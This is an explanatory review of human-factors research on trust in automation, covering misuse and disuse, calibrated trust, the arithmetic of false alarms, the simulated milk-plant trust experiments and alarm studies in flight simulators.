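# Trust in automation: how false alarms, transparency and user control affect whether people adopt AI systems

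## What trust in automation is, and why most alarms can be false

Trust in automation is a subject within human factors research, which studies how people work with machines. Automation is any technology that selects information, makes decisions or controls a process in a person's place, such as an autopilot, a smoke detector or an AI system that writes software. Psychologists and engineers began studying trust in automation in the 1980s because people switch off or ignore systems that would help them, and follow systems that are wrong.

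*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that supplied the field's standard definition of trust, opens with cases of too much trust and too little. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take over even as it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automated controllers, and the mills missed benefits the controllers could have brought.

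Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, had already named the two failures misuse and disuse. Misuse means relying on automation when one should not, and disuse means neglecting automation that would help. They said that false alarms commonly cause disuse, and they put much of the blame on designers who forget how rare the dangerous event is when they decide how easily an alarm should go off. This section explains the arithmetic after defining trust.

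### An attitude with three grounds

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent (a person or a machine) will help someone reach their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Both conditions matter, because people don't need to trust a calculator whose answer they already know, and trust hardly matters when a wrong answer would have no consequences.

Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and place it in a model from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. For example, a driver believes that her route planner has been right all month, feels that she can count on it, intends to follow it today, and takes the exit it recommends. But an operator who trusts the automation and intends to use it may still not do so, because there is no time to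 engage it or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

Some researchers use "trust" to mean an intention, which forms after the attitude. In 1995, the management scholars Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024) connect the two definitions in *Trust Us*, where a person forms the intention by weighing the attitude against the perceived risk of the situation. In their example, someone says she trusts her navigation system at rush hour but stays on her usual road. Two studies of trust can therefore seem to conflict when one has recorded what people say and the other what they are willing to do.

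Lee and See sort the grounds for trust under three headings, which go back to earlier work by Lee and the psychologist Neville Moray:

- Performance is what the automation does: how reliable, predictable and capable it has been.
- Process is how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation at hand.
- Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether someone is using it for that.

A driver may trust a lane-keeping car because it has held its lane for a year, because she knows that it follows the painted lines, or because its makers designed it for motorways and she is on one. She can predict from the second reason, but not from the first, that the car may fail when snow covers the lines. People also guess how a system works from its results, or what results it will produce from what its makers intended. Drawing on studies of trust between people, Lee and See expect trust based on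 a single reason to be fragile and trust based on several to be sturdier.

### Trust, dependence and adoption

Dependence is a behavior rather than a feeling. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, defines it as acting on a system's recommendation or using the automation, as when a driver lets the car steer. Adoption is a further step, in which people choose to use a system regularly when they are free not to. A control-room operator whose employer installed an alarm has not adopted it, though she decides many times a shift whether to depend on it. Someone else may gladly adopt a writing assistant but discard half of what it produces.

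People who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more, although many researchers have used one as a stand-in for the other. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed the published correlations between the two and found them quite low on average. In experiments that varied how reliable the automation was, better reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence. The low correlations concern differences between people, so one person's trust may still affect that person's behaviour as a system improves or fails. Even so, a higher trust score can't be assumed to mean more use.

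Trust and use did not match among students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026). They complained of AI systems' invented facts and shallow reasoning, and one called AI "terrible at math", yet they used it because it was available: "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option". They trusted human experts but seldom went to them because asking could be embarrassing. The interviews suggest that availability and embarrassment affect behaviour independently of trust, though they cannot show how common this is.

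The word "reliance" has two senses. Lee and See use it broadly, for any use of automation, as do most recent papers on AI advice. Alarm researchers use a narrower sense, which comes from the engineering psychologist Joachim Meyer. In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012) describe compliance as acting as if there is a problem when the alarm sounds, and reliance as acting as if there is none while the alarm is silent. From here on, "dependence" means the broad sense, and "reliance" means only Meyer's narrow one, except in quotations and titles.

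### How researchers measure them

Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, counted thirty ways of measuring trust in automation. Most are questionnaires or records of behaviour, and a few are physical measurements such as heart rate, eye movements or brain activity. The most common method was a questionnaire that the researchers had written themselves, often a single question about how far the person trusts the system. This makes results hard to compare across studies.

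The most widely used published trust questionnaire dates from 2000 and has twelve statements, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am confident in the system", which people rate from 1 to 7. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, checked whether it still works for AI. In their first study, 270 people each read a short story in which a self-driving car, an assistant that picks phone plans or an app that diagnoses illness performed either well or badly. For the diagnosis app, the average score was 4.66 after the good story and 2.66 after the bad one, and the gaps for the other two systems were similar. The scores also predicted whether readers said they would follow the system's next recommendation, but the study did not test whether they actually would. McGrath and colleagues also produced a three-question version, short enough to repeat during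 a task.

Researchers also measure trust through behaviour, by counting how often people follow advice, hand over a task, check the system's work or take back control. Someone who agrees with a system may have reached the same answer unaided, so some studies ask for the person's own answer first and count only the cases where the system's differs. Even then, these measures don't show why the person made the choice. Kohn and colleagues point out that busy people may go along with automation because they have no attention to spare. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* (2026) notes that two people can make the same decision when only one of them thinks the system is trustworthy.

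Response times are even harder to interpret. Researchers usually infer trust when someone accepts a recommendation quickly, but they may also infer it when someone reacts slowly to an event the automation should have handled, on the theory that the person had stopped watching. Kohn and colleagues report mixed evidence for the second inference and note that some researchers advise caution with it.

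### Calibrated trust

If both misuse and disuse do harm, more trust is not always better. Lee and See set the goal as calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what the system can do. Trust above that level is overtrust, which tends towards misuse, and trust below it is distrust, which tends towards disuse. In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) used this idea to interpret questionnaire answers about facial recognition by police and payment by face. They treated "I trust it completely" as a possible warning sign, and "moderately" and "mostly" as the healthy range. The healthy range for another system depends on the system and on what is at stake, so a trust score is hard to interpret without that context.

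Trust needs to do more than match a system's ability on average. Lee and See add that it should have resolution, which means it changes a lot when the system's ability changes a lot. It should also have specificity, which means it follows the particular function in use and the current conditions, not just the system's general reputation.

Suppose a system gives 100 yes-or-no recommendations and 80 are right. A user who knows the 80% figure, but cannot tell good advice from bad, follows 80 recommendations at random and does the opposite of the other 20. On average, she follows 64 good recommendations and 16 bad ones, and rejects 16 good and 4 bad, so she makes 68 correct decisions. She would have made 80 correct decisions by following every recommendation, and 100 by rejecting only the bad ones.

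For this reason, recent studies of AI advice score each case separately. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 such experiments, which count how often people accept wrong advice and how often they reject right advice. These errors correspond closely to misuse and disuse, and Raees and Papangelis argue that trust scores reveal neither. Twenty of the 22 experiments tested novices, so the results are weaker evidence about people who use a system every day in their work.

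Disuse can occur even when a system is accurate and people get feedback. Wiczorek and colleagues had sixty students search blurred images for the digit 3, aided by a red or green cue, and told them after every image whether they had been right. In all four conditions, including one in which 90% of the red cues and 95% of the green cues were correct, the students told targets from non-targets less well than they would have by simply following the cue.

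### The four outcomes of an alarm

An alarm is the simplest kind of advice. The system measures something, such as the density of smoke, and sounds when the reading passes a threshold. Since the event is either real or not and the alarm either sounds or does not, there are four outcomes:

| | Alarm sounds | Alarm stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Real event | Hit | Miss |
| Harmless situation | False alarm | Correct silence |

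Burnt toast and a small fire can give the same reading on a smoke detector, so no threshold separates them perfectly. Lowering the threshold catches more fires but also causes more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Reducing both missed fires and false alarms requires a better sensor or better use of its data.

Two rates describe the device. The hit rate is the share of real events that set it off. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless situations that set it off. The person who hears the alarm has a different question, namely how likely this alarm is to be true. The answer is the positive predictive value:

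positive predictive value = hits ÷ (hits + false alarms)

This value depends on the two rates and also on the base rate, which is how often the event occurs at all. With h for the hit rate, f for the false alarm rate and b for the base rate, Bayes' theorem gives:

positive predictive value = (h × b) ÷ (h × b + f × (1 − b))

Suppose a system monitors 1,000 situations, of which 10 are real events. It detects 90% of real events and has a false alarm rate of 10%, which means it also sounds in 10% of harmless situations. It catches 9 of the 10 events and raises 99 false alarms in the 990 harmless situations, so about 92% of its 108 alarms are false. With a false alarm rate of 1%, it would raise about 10 false alarms. About 52% of its alarms would still be false, even though it would stay silent in 99% of harmless situations.

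In the table's third row, the designers get the lower false alarm rate by raising the original sensor's threshold, without improving the sensor. The hit rate in that row assumes that readings from real and harmless situations form two bell curves of equal width, the usual textbook model. The fourth row shows the original system when the event is ten times as common.

| System, per 1,000 situations | Real events | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
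|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 9 | 1 | 99 | 8% |
| Better sensor, false alarm rate 1% | 10 | 9 | 1 | about 10 | 48% |
| Original sensor, higher threshold, false alarm rate 1% | 10 | about 6 | about 4 | about 10 | 38% |
| Original, more frequent event | 100 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 50% |

Raising the threshold makes the alarms more believable but misses about three more real events. In the last row, the device is unchanged, yet its alarms go from mostly false to equally likely to be true or false. A system that does well in a trial with many staged emergencies can therefore badly disappoint its users in ordinary service. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, showed the same problem for cars. Collisions are so rare that even a sensitive warning with a low false alarm rate will mostly sound when no collision is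 coming.

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, suggest that users learn the predictive value from experience but never learn the technical rates. That seems right, since users don't notice the 891 harmless situations in which the original system stayed silent. An engineer can therefore correctly report a 10% false alarm rate even though the user finds that 92% of the alarms are false.

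Some papers use "false alarm rate" for the share of harmless situations that trigger an alarm (10% in the example), and others use it for the share of alarms that are false (92%). Wickens and Colcombe (2007), for instance, write in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* that rare events push up the false alarm rate if the designer wants few misses. If the alarm threshold is fixed, rarer events raise the share of alarms that are false but don't change the share of harmless situations that trigger an alarm. Readers therefore need to check whether a quoted rate is a share of harmless situations or of alarms.

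An alarm that is usually false can still be worth having. In the original example, the chance of a real event rises from 1% to 8% when the alarm sounds and falls to about 0.1% when it doesn't. With 11 false alarms for every true one, responding to all of them is worthwhile only if the benefit of answering a true alarm is more than 11 times the loss from answering a false one. This is clearly the case for a smoke detector in a bedroom, but it may not be for a nurse or a pilot with other urgent work. Ignoring the alarm is then not irrational, even though the person will eventually ignore a real event. After many false alarms, people may respond to true ones more slowly or not at all, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect.

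### What users can see and what they can change

Designers who want people to depend on a system appropriately can improve the system itself, or they can alter what its users see or control. What a system shows about itself goes by the name of transparency, and it comes in several kinds:

- its general workings
- its reasons for one particular output
- its uncertainty about that output
- its track record
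- its purpose and intended limits.

Configurability is what the user can change:

- a single output, by editing or overriding it
- the threshold at which an alarm sounds
- the permissions that determine what the system may do without asking
- whether the system runs at all.

Overriding an output changes one case, while moving the alarm threshold affects every later alarm. Moving the threshold also means accepting more misses to get fewer false alarms, or the reverse.

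## The simulated milk plant: how trust grows, falls and recovers

In 1987 the psychologist Bonnie Muir proposed that people come to trust machines much as they come to trust each other. She and Neville Moray tested the idea with a simulated milk pasteurising plant, in which operators could run a pump by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. Moray and John Lee then used such a plant to track how trust changed during and after a fault, and to predict when operators would switch to manual control. In these experiments the pump delivered the wrong amount of milk or its display showed the wrong figure, faults that differ from false alarms, and the operator had to decide whether to keep using it.

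### The plant and its faults

In *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020), Jieun Lee rebuilt the plant in software to repeat Muir and Moray's experiment. Raw milk flows into a vat, and a pump sends it through a heater to a valve. Milk between 70 and 85°C goes on to the output vat, cooler milk returns to the first vat, and hotter milk has burnt and goes to waste. The operator tries to pasteurise as much milk as possible without emptying the first vat, which would shut down the plant. She always controls the heating herself. For the pump, she can type in each flow rate or switch on a controller that matches the pump to the incoming milk, and she can switch between the two at any time.

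Each operator worked with nine versions of the plant, which combined three pump behaviours with three displays. The pump delivered exactly the flow requested, 10% too much, or a flow that varied at random around the request. The display showed the true flow, a figure 10% too high, or a figure with random errors. After each run, operators marked on a 100-millimetre line how far they trusted the pump.

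In *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (1996), Muir and Moray reported that operators' trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered trust, even a fault that didn't affect the plant's output. Distrust of one function of a component spread to its other functions, but not to independent equipment in the same plant, so operators who doubted the pump did not begin to doubt the valve. Operators used automation they trusted and did the work by hand when they distrusted it.

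Muir had also predicted the order in which trust develops, borrowing from research on close relationships. She expected people to judge a machine first by its predictability (whether it acts consistently), later by its dependability (whether they can count on it as a whole), and finally by faith that it will cope with situations they have not yet seen. Muir and Moray found the reverse order, in which faith was the best predictor of overall trust at the start, later dependability, and finally predictability. This makes some sense, since newcomers have to decide whether to use a machine before they have seen much of what it does. But Lee and See cite a field study by Shoshana Zuboff in which workers moved from trial and error to understanding and then to faith, which is closer to Muir's original prediction.

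### How trust falls and returns

John Lee took up the question of timing in his doctoral research with Moray. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, found that the effects of a fault on trust spread over several trials, whether the fault was brief or continuing. He and Moray fitted an equation to the ratings. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, reproduce it in a US Air Force report that adapts it to fighter pilots. With the coefficients multiplied out, it reads:

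trust now = 0.570 × trust before
+ 0.062 × performance now − 0.013 × performance before
− 0.740 × fault now + 0.296 × fault before

"Before" means one interval earlier, and the intervals were six minutes long. The terms work as follows:

- Trust runs from 1 to 10. The first term carries 57% of the last rating into the present one, which gives trust its inertia.
- Performance is what the operator and the automation achieve together, as a percentage of the best possible. A fall of ten points lowers trust by 0.62 at once.
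- Fault is the gap between the setting the operator asked for and what the system delivered. Lee and Moray coded average gaps of 15, 20, 30 and 35% as 1, 2, 3 and 4. The smallest fault therefore costs 0.74 points of trust at once and the largest costs 2.96, before counting any loss of performance.
- The two remaining "before" terms adjust for the previous interval's performance and fault. After a fault ends, the positive fault term speeds up the recovery.

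Suppose performance holds steady at 80% and trust settles at 9.1, as the equation predicts. A fault then lowers performance to 60% for one interval, after which performance returns to 80%.

| Interval | Trust, 15% fault | Trust, 35% fault |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| During the fault | 7.1 | 4.9 |
| One interval after | 8.5 | 8.2 |
| Two intervals after | 8.8 | 8.6 |
| Three intervals after | 8.9 | 8.8 |
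| Four intervals after | 9.0 | 8.9 |

Trust falls within one interval and is still slightly below its old level 24 minutes after the fault has gone. Most of the lost trust returns in the first interval without a fault, and only the rest recovers slowly.

When a fault continued in the 1992 experiment, trust fell to its lowest point and then began to recover while the fault was still there, though not to its earlier level, according to Jieun Lee. In the equation, a constant fault can only hold trust down, so this recovery has to come from better performance. Operators who learn to work around a bad pump can bring the plant's output back up, which restores some of their trust.

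Moray told Raeth and Reising that adding earlier intervals did not improve the equation's fit, so an old fault affects current trust only through its effect on earlier trust. This holds for the faults that Lee and Moray tested, none of which averaged more than 35%. When Raeth and Reising extended the scale to cover a complete breakdown, they coded it as 5, but Lee advised them that 5 corresponded more plausibly to a 45% fault. The equation is therefore a poor guide to what happens when automation fails completely.

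Victor Riley, who studied how pilots use automation, suggested to Raeth and Reising that people who can do a task themselves will switch failed automation off quickly but be slower to turn it back on once it works again. His own experiments supported this. If he is right, people can leave automation off after a fault is fixed for longer than the trust ratings would suggest.

### Trust minus self-confidence

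People who distrust an automatic controller may still use it if they trust themselves even less. In 1994, Lee and Moray published a second equation, which predicts how much of the time an operator will use the controller. It has four parts: how much she used it in the previous interval, her trust in it minus her confidence in her own manual skill, her personal bias for or against automation, and a random term.

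Suppose an operator rates her trust in the automatic pump at 70 out of 100 and her confidence in running it by hand at 50. Her trust is 20 points higher than her confidence, so she has reason to leave the pump on automatic. A fault then cuts her trust to 40, which is 10 points below her confidence, and she now has reason to switch to manual control. A colleague whose trust also falls to 40, but whose confidence is only 20, still has reason to leave the pump on automatic.

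Habit delays the switch to manual control. Suppose 70% of the operator's current use of the automatic pump carries over to the next interval and her bias adds 15 percentage points. Each point of difference between her trust in the pump and her confidence in herself adds half a percentage point if trust is higher and subtracts half if it is lower. These weights are invented for the example. Before the fault, she would settle at using the automatic pump 83% of the time. Afterwards her use would fall to 68%, 58%, 50% and 45% over the next four intervals, so for about three intervals she would still use the pump at least half the time despite trusting it less than herself.

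In the dissertation, John Lee reports that an equation of this type accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in the use of the plant's three automatic controllers. That is a close fit for human behaviour, but trust explains only part of it, because the equation also includes each person's bias and people's tendency to go on doing what they were just doing. A further experiment with different faults gave similar results. It also showed that the biases matched the operators' general attitudes to automation, so they probably reflected real differences between operators.

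This rule matters to designers because an expert who is confident of doing better may not use even a more reliable pump. A novice may depend on a bad one for lack of an alternative. Training in manual control could reduce the novice's misuse of automation but worsen the expert's disuse of it.

Besides switching to manual, operators expressed doubt by checking the automation more often. Lee found this in the last experiment by tracking which information they looked at. Usage records therefore overstate how much people depend on a system that they leave on but watch closely.

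### Thirty years later, with new operators

Muir and Moray's experiments were small, and Jieun Lee repeated them with only a few more people. The participants were twelve male students at a Japanese university, three of whom were excluded from the analysis because they failed to keep enough milk in the vat. The remaining nine used the automatic pump about 64% of the time, against 12% in the original. Their trust averaged 83 on the 100-point scale when the display was accurate and 75 when it was randomly wrong. Errors in the pump itself did not significantly affect trust, whereas Muir and Moray had found that both kinds of fault did. The order of trust did not reappear either, as dependability was the best predictor throughout. FORRT, an open-science project that keeps an atlas of replications, lists the published version of Lee's experiment as a failed replication.

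I would not read this as strong evidence that trust ignores faults.

Nine of the twelve students noticed that something was wrong, but they could not tell errors in the pump from errors in the display, so they could not adjust their trust to the fault. Lee had to guess some of the original plant's settings, and suggests that the lower flow rates in the new version made the plant harder to understand.

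Runs with higher trust ratings again tended to have more automatic control, but the correlation was weak, at 0.31, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. This figure is hard to interpret because three of the nine students used only manual control and another three used only the automatic pump. Like the low correlations that Patton and Wickens reviewed, it mostly reflects differences between people.

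Lee offers two explanations for the much greater use of the automatic pump: automation had become an ordinary part of life since the 1980s, and the students found manual control difficult and expected the machine to score better. The second fits the 1994 rule well, but it remains a guess because this experiment did not measure self-confidence.

Trust seems to recover more completely in some other settings. Lee describes a driving experiment by Kraus and colleagues (2019) in which an automated car occasionally asked the driver to take back control. Trust dipped just after each request and then kept rising. One likely reason for the difference is that the car announced its limits, while the milk pump went wrong without warning.

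Most of these participants were also new to the systems they used. Lee and See cite work by Riley in which pilots, who were used to automation, trusted and depended on it more than students did. They add that some people's trust changes a lot when a system's ability changes, while other people's hardly changes. An equation fitted to a group's ratings can therefore describe the average well even if it is wrong for many individuals.

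### Does performance matter most?

Muir and Moray's main finding, that people judge automation by its competence, has held up better than the details. Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011), in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, pooled the results of earlier studies of robots. Ten of these studies reported correlations with trust:

| What researchers related to trust | Average correlation |
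|---|---|
| Robot's performance, such as its reliability | 0.34 |
| Robot's other attributes, such as its personality or likeness to a human | 0.03 |
| Characteristics of the person | 0.09 |
| Task and surroundings | 0.11 |

In experiments that compared groups, performance again had the largest effect, at 0.71 standard deviations, against 0.47 for the robot's other attributes. But only two experiments varied performance, so the gap between these figures may not be reliable. Only two examined characteristics of the person, and Hancock and colleagues warn against concluding that these don't matter. They also found little research on false alarms by robots. In nearly all the studies, participants reported their trust only once, after a single interaction, so the results could not show trust falling and recovering as it did in the milk plant.

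Another weakness of pooled averages is that they depend on what the experimenters chose to vary. If one team compares a robot that nearly always works with one that often fails, and another compares two robots with slightly different faces, performance will look more important than appearance partly because the first team made a bigger change.

For AI, Kaplan, Kessler and colleagues (2021) pooled 65 articles in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* and found that characteristics of the user, the AI system and the setting all helped to predict trust. These included the system's reliability, but also traits that don't affect how well it performs, such as its likeness to a human. This is a problem for calibrated trust, because a designer can use such traits to raise trust without improving the system.

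The more recent *A meta-analysis of vulnerability and trust in human–robot interaction* sorted studies by the kind of risk users faced. It recommends improving a robot's performance above all when users are unsure how reliable it will be. Support for this is limited, since only one of the two statistical models was significant.

Samaniego Cho, Hainselin and colleagues (2026) pooled 40 studies in *The Role of Trust and Attitudes In the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence*. People who expected AI to be useful and to perform well trusted it more and had better attitudes towards it, and trust and attitudes in turn predicted whether they intended to use it. Expected performance therefore seems to matter for adoption as well as for trust, although an intention to use AI is weaker evidence of adoption than the milk plant's record of which controls people used.

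## False alarms in flight simulators and air traffic control

The milk plant's operators could watch a bad pump at work. People who depend on an alarm have less evidence for judging it, because it is silent most of the time and most of its alarms may be false. Psychologists have studied how people respond to such alarms in laboratories, flight simulators and air traffic control centres. The experiments found more harm from false alarms than the main study of real controllers did.

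### The cry-wolf hypothesis

In his book *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz argued that every false alarm makes a warning system less credible, so people react less to the next warning even if it is true. In his experiments, he threatened volunteers with an electric shock, called it off, and found that they showed less fear when he threatened them again.

In 1995 the psychologist James Bliss and two colleagues tested how often people answer unreliable alarms. Participants worked on another task while alarms sounded, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About nine in ten participants answered a share of alarms roughly equal to the share that were true, a pattern psychologists call probability matching. The others answered nearly all of the alarms or nearly none.

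Probability matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones, just as following a random 80% of a system's recommendations was in the first section. If 25 of 100 alarms are true, answering 25 at random produces an average of 62.5 correct decisions, while ignoring them all produces 75. Answering every alarm is better than ignoring them all if the benefit of catching an event is more than three times the harm of answering a false one, but answering a random quarter is never the best choice.

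Outside such experiments, people can usually check whether an alarm is correct. A pilot can look at the gauge behind the alarm, and a controller can look at the radar. Much of the disagreement between later studies seems to come from differences in how easy checking was and how much depended on it.

### Acting on alarms and acting on silence

Joachim Meyer's distinction between compliance and reliance leads to a prediction about which errors do which damage. As Wiczorek and colleagues explain it, compliance should depend only on the positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are true. Reliance should depend only on how often silence is right, which is the negative predictive value:

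negative predictive value = correct silences ÷ (correct silences + misses)

The system in the first section that monitored 1,000 situations was correctly silent 891 times and missed one event. Its silence was therefore right 99.9% of the time, although 92% of its alarms were false. A sensible user would doubt its alarms but get on with other work while it was quiet. If a system missed many events but never raised a false alarm, she would act on its alarms at once but keep checking the gauges during silence, which would take attention away from her other work.

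If the prediction is right, designers can use the alarm threshold to choose between weakening compliance and weakening reliance. Lowering it would weaken compliance but strengthen reliance. But if people have a single level of trust in the whole system, frequent false alarms will also make them less confident that nothing is wrong when no alarm sounds.

### False alarms against misses

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) describes two earlier experiments in which pilots flew a simulated drone, searched for targets and watched four gauges with the help of an alarm. Misses affected only reliance, as Meyer's distinction predicts. False alarms seemed to affect both reliance and compliance, and eye tracking showed that frequent false alarms drew pilots' attention to the gauges and away from their other tasks. But pilots in these studies typically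 encountered only two or three errors of one kind, so the evidence was weak.

Dixon and colleagues therefore designed an experiment with many more errors, published in a journal the following year. Thirty-two students each did two tasks at once. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to work out the gauge's value, compare it with a permitted range that changed every 30 seconds, and press a key if it went out of range. For three of the four groups, a synthetic voice announced when an automated aid had detected a failure.

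Each student did 80 trials, half of which contained a failure. One aid made no errors, one made only false alarms, and one made only misses. The two imperfect aids were each right in 48 of the 80 trials, or 60%. The experimenters told the students in advance which kind of error to expect.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms that were true | – | 40 of 40 | 40 of 72 | 8 of 8 |
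| Silences that were right | – | 40 of 40 | 8 of 8 | 40 of 72 |
| Seconds to report a failure after a true alarm | 0.91 | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |
| Ability to tell failures from normal readings (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

The unaided students heard no alarms, so their reporting time comes from the corresponding trials without one. A higher d′ means better discrimination.

False alarms harmed compliance, but misses did not. Students whose aid gave false alarms took about four times as long to answer a true alarm as those with a perfect aid, and nearly twice as long as students with no aid took to notice the failure themselves. They also detected failures less accurately than unaided students. Students whose aid missed failures answered its true alarms as fast as those with a perfect aid.

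Dixon and colleagues measured reliance by how well students did the joystick task in the seconds before any failure or alarm. A student who trusted the aid's silence would have concentrated on the joystick. Average tracking error was roughly 100 to 130 in the groups with a perfect aid or no aid, 182 in the group whose aid missed failures, and 243 in the group whose aid gave false alarms. The difference between the two imperfect aids was not statistically significant, but false alarms clearly worsened tracking compared with a perfect aid. Students in the false-alarm group therefore seemed to be checking the gauge even when the aid was silent, although it never missed a failure.

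Students whose aid gave false alarms also wrongly agreed with 35% of them, whereas students whose aid missed events wrongly accepted only 5% of the misses. The group with false alarms therefore showed both disuse, by acting too slowly on correct warnings, and misuse, by accepting false ones too readily.

Dixon and colleagues suggest three reasons why false alarms might affect behaviour when the aid is silent. The alarms may have interrupted the joystick task so often that students could not concentrate on it. False alarms are also easier to notice than misses, so they may have convinced students that the aid was bad in general. Finally, students may have been reading the gauge early to be ready for the next alarm, but Dixon and colleagues doubt this because the students responded more slowly, not faster.

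This alternative explanation deserves more weight than the researchers give it. In 72 of the 80 trials, an alarm sounded between 5 and 12 seconds after the start, and 32 of those alarms were false. So reading a difficult gauge in advance was reasonable, even for a student who fully believed that silence meant safety. The experiment shows that false alarms took attention away from the joystick, but not that distrust of silence was the cause. It also had only eight students in each group, and the researchers excluded one student for unusually poor tracking.

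### Does a false alarm make silence suspect?

Wiczorek and colleagues avoided several of these problems in their test with blurred images. The green cue made "no threat" as visible as "threat". Each cueing system produced both misses and false alarms, and the feedback after each image showed both equally clearly.

They measured compliance and reliance by how much evidence a student needed before reporting the digit 3. Signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling signals from noise, expresses this as a number called c:

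c = −½ × (z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate))

Both rates measure the student's responses, not the cueing system's. The function z converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Compliance is how far c falls after a red cue, and reliance is how far it rises after a green cue, both compared with images that had no cue.

Suppose that without a cue a student reports a 3 in 70% of the images that contain one and 30% of those that don't. Her c is 0. After a red cue these rates rise to 90% and 60%, c drops to −0.77, and her compliance is 0.77. If a green cue lowered the no-cue rates to 40% and 10%, her reliance would also be 0.77. If it left them unchanged, her reliance would be 0.

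Compliance hardly changed whether 75% or 95% of the green cues were right, but reliance depended on the red cues. In two groups, 90% of the green cues were right. The group whose red cues were right 95% of the time relied on the green ones, but the group whose red cues were right only 75% of the time did not. The students in the second group ignored useful information, since a green cue lowered the chance of a 3 from 50% to 10%.

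This is harder to explain by saying that false alarms are more noticeable. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear missing a target more than raising a false alarm, so any sign of unreliability makes them stop relying on an all-clear. They point to an experiment by Gérard and Manzey (2010) in which a few misses cut reliance sharply, while compliance fell only after a larger drop in the share of alarms that were true.

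*Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, 2014) analyses what appears to be the same experiment more fully. Response times showed the same lopsided pattern as c, but the students' ratings of their own confidence did not, so behaviour and stated attitudes again differed.

*The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* (Chancey, 2016) reported a result closer to Meyer's original prediction. Eighty-eight people flew a simulated aircraft while responding to a signalling system that was either 90% or 60% reliable. The system's errors were mostly false alarms for half of the participants and mostly misses for the other half. Lower reliability reduced compliance only in the false-alarm group and reliance only in the miss group.

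Chancey also tested whether trust explained these effects. He checked whether reliability changed people's trust and whether that trust predicted their behavior. He found this pattern for false alarms, but only among participants in the high-risk condition. Trust in the system's purpose linked false alarms to compliance. Trust in its process also linked them to reliance, even though reliability had no overall effect on reliance in that group. Misses reduced reliance, but with no detectable effect through trust. This makes sense, since a person who knows that a system misses events has a reason to watch the gauges regardless of how she feels about it.

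### When false alarms do little harm

Student pilots did better with more false alarms in one of the simulator studies. Wickens and Colcombe had them steer with a joystick while a cockpit display warned of aircraft that would pass within three miles. In the first experiment the alert made as many misses as false alarms. In the second, the researchers lowered its threshold:

| | Alerts that were true | Silences that were right |
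|---|---|---|
| Neutral threshold | 36 of 46 (78%) | 24 of 34 (71%) |
| Lower threshold | 42 of 58 (72%) | 18 of 22 (82%) |

With the lower threshold, pilots complied less but steered better and judged conflicts more accurately. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that some extra false alarms are worth accepting to avoid misses. But Colcombe reported in her doctoral dissertation that aids with more false alarms worsened performance on the concurrent task.

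Lowering the alert threshold makes silence more believable, which lets pilots concentrate on flying, but the extra alarms interrupt them. Wickens and Colcombe expected these effects to offset each other at least partly, and they note that earlier experiments had given ambiguous results. Their alert also remained fairly believable at the lower threshold, where 72% of its warnings were true, compared with 56% in the experiment by Dixon and colleagues.

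People may answer nearly every alarm if checking takes little effort. Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton (2014), in *A Process Model of Trust in Automation*, had sixty students operate a simulated mining drill and switch to another window when a chime indicated that a cart was full. Four groups had alarms with the same underlying accuracy but different thresholds, from one that caught 67% of full carts with a 3% false alarm rate to one that caught 91% with a 15% rate. The students answered about 97% of the alarms, and neither this share nor how quickly they responded differed significantly between groups.

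The scoring explains why. Students earned three minerals for each second they kept the drill on target, and 100 for correctly reporting a full cart. If looking at the cart took five seconds, a student gave up 15 minerals, so looking was worthwhile whenever the alarm had more than about a 15% chance of being true. Zuniga and colleagues report that more than half of the alarms were correct in each of the four groups. They built a computer model that learned only which actions had brought rewards and kept no record of the alarm's accuracy, and it reproduced how often the students in each group followed alarms. Their result shows that people can keep answering alarms for practical reasons. They did not measure trust, so we can't tell whether the false alarms changed what the students thought of the system.

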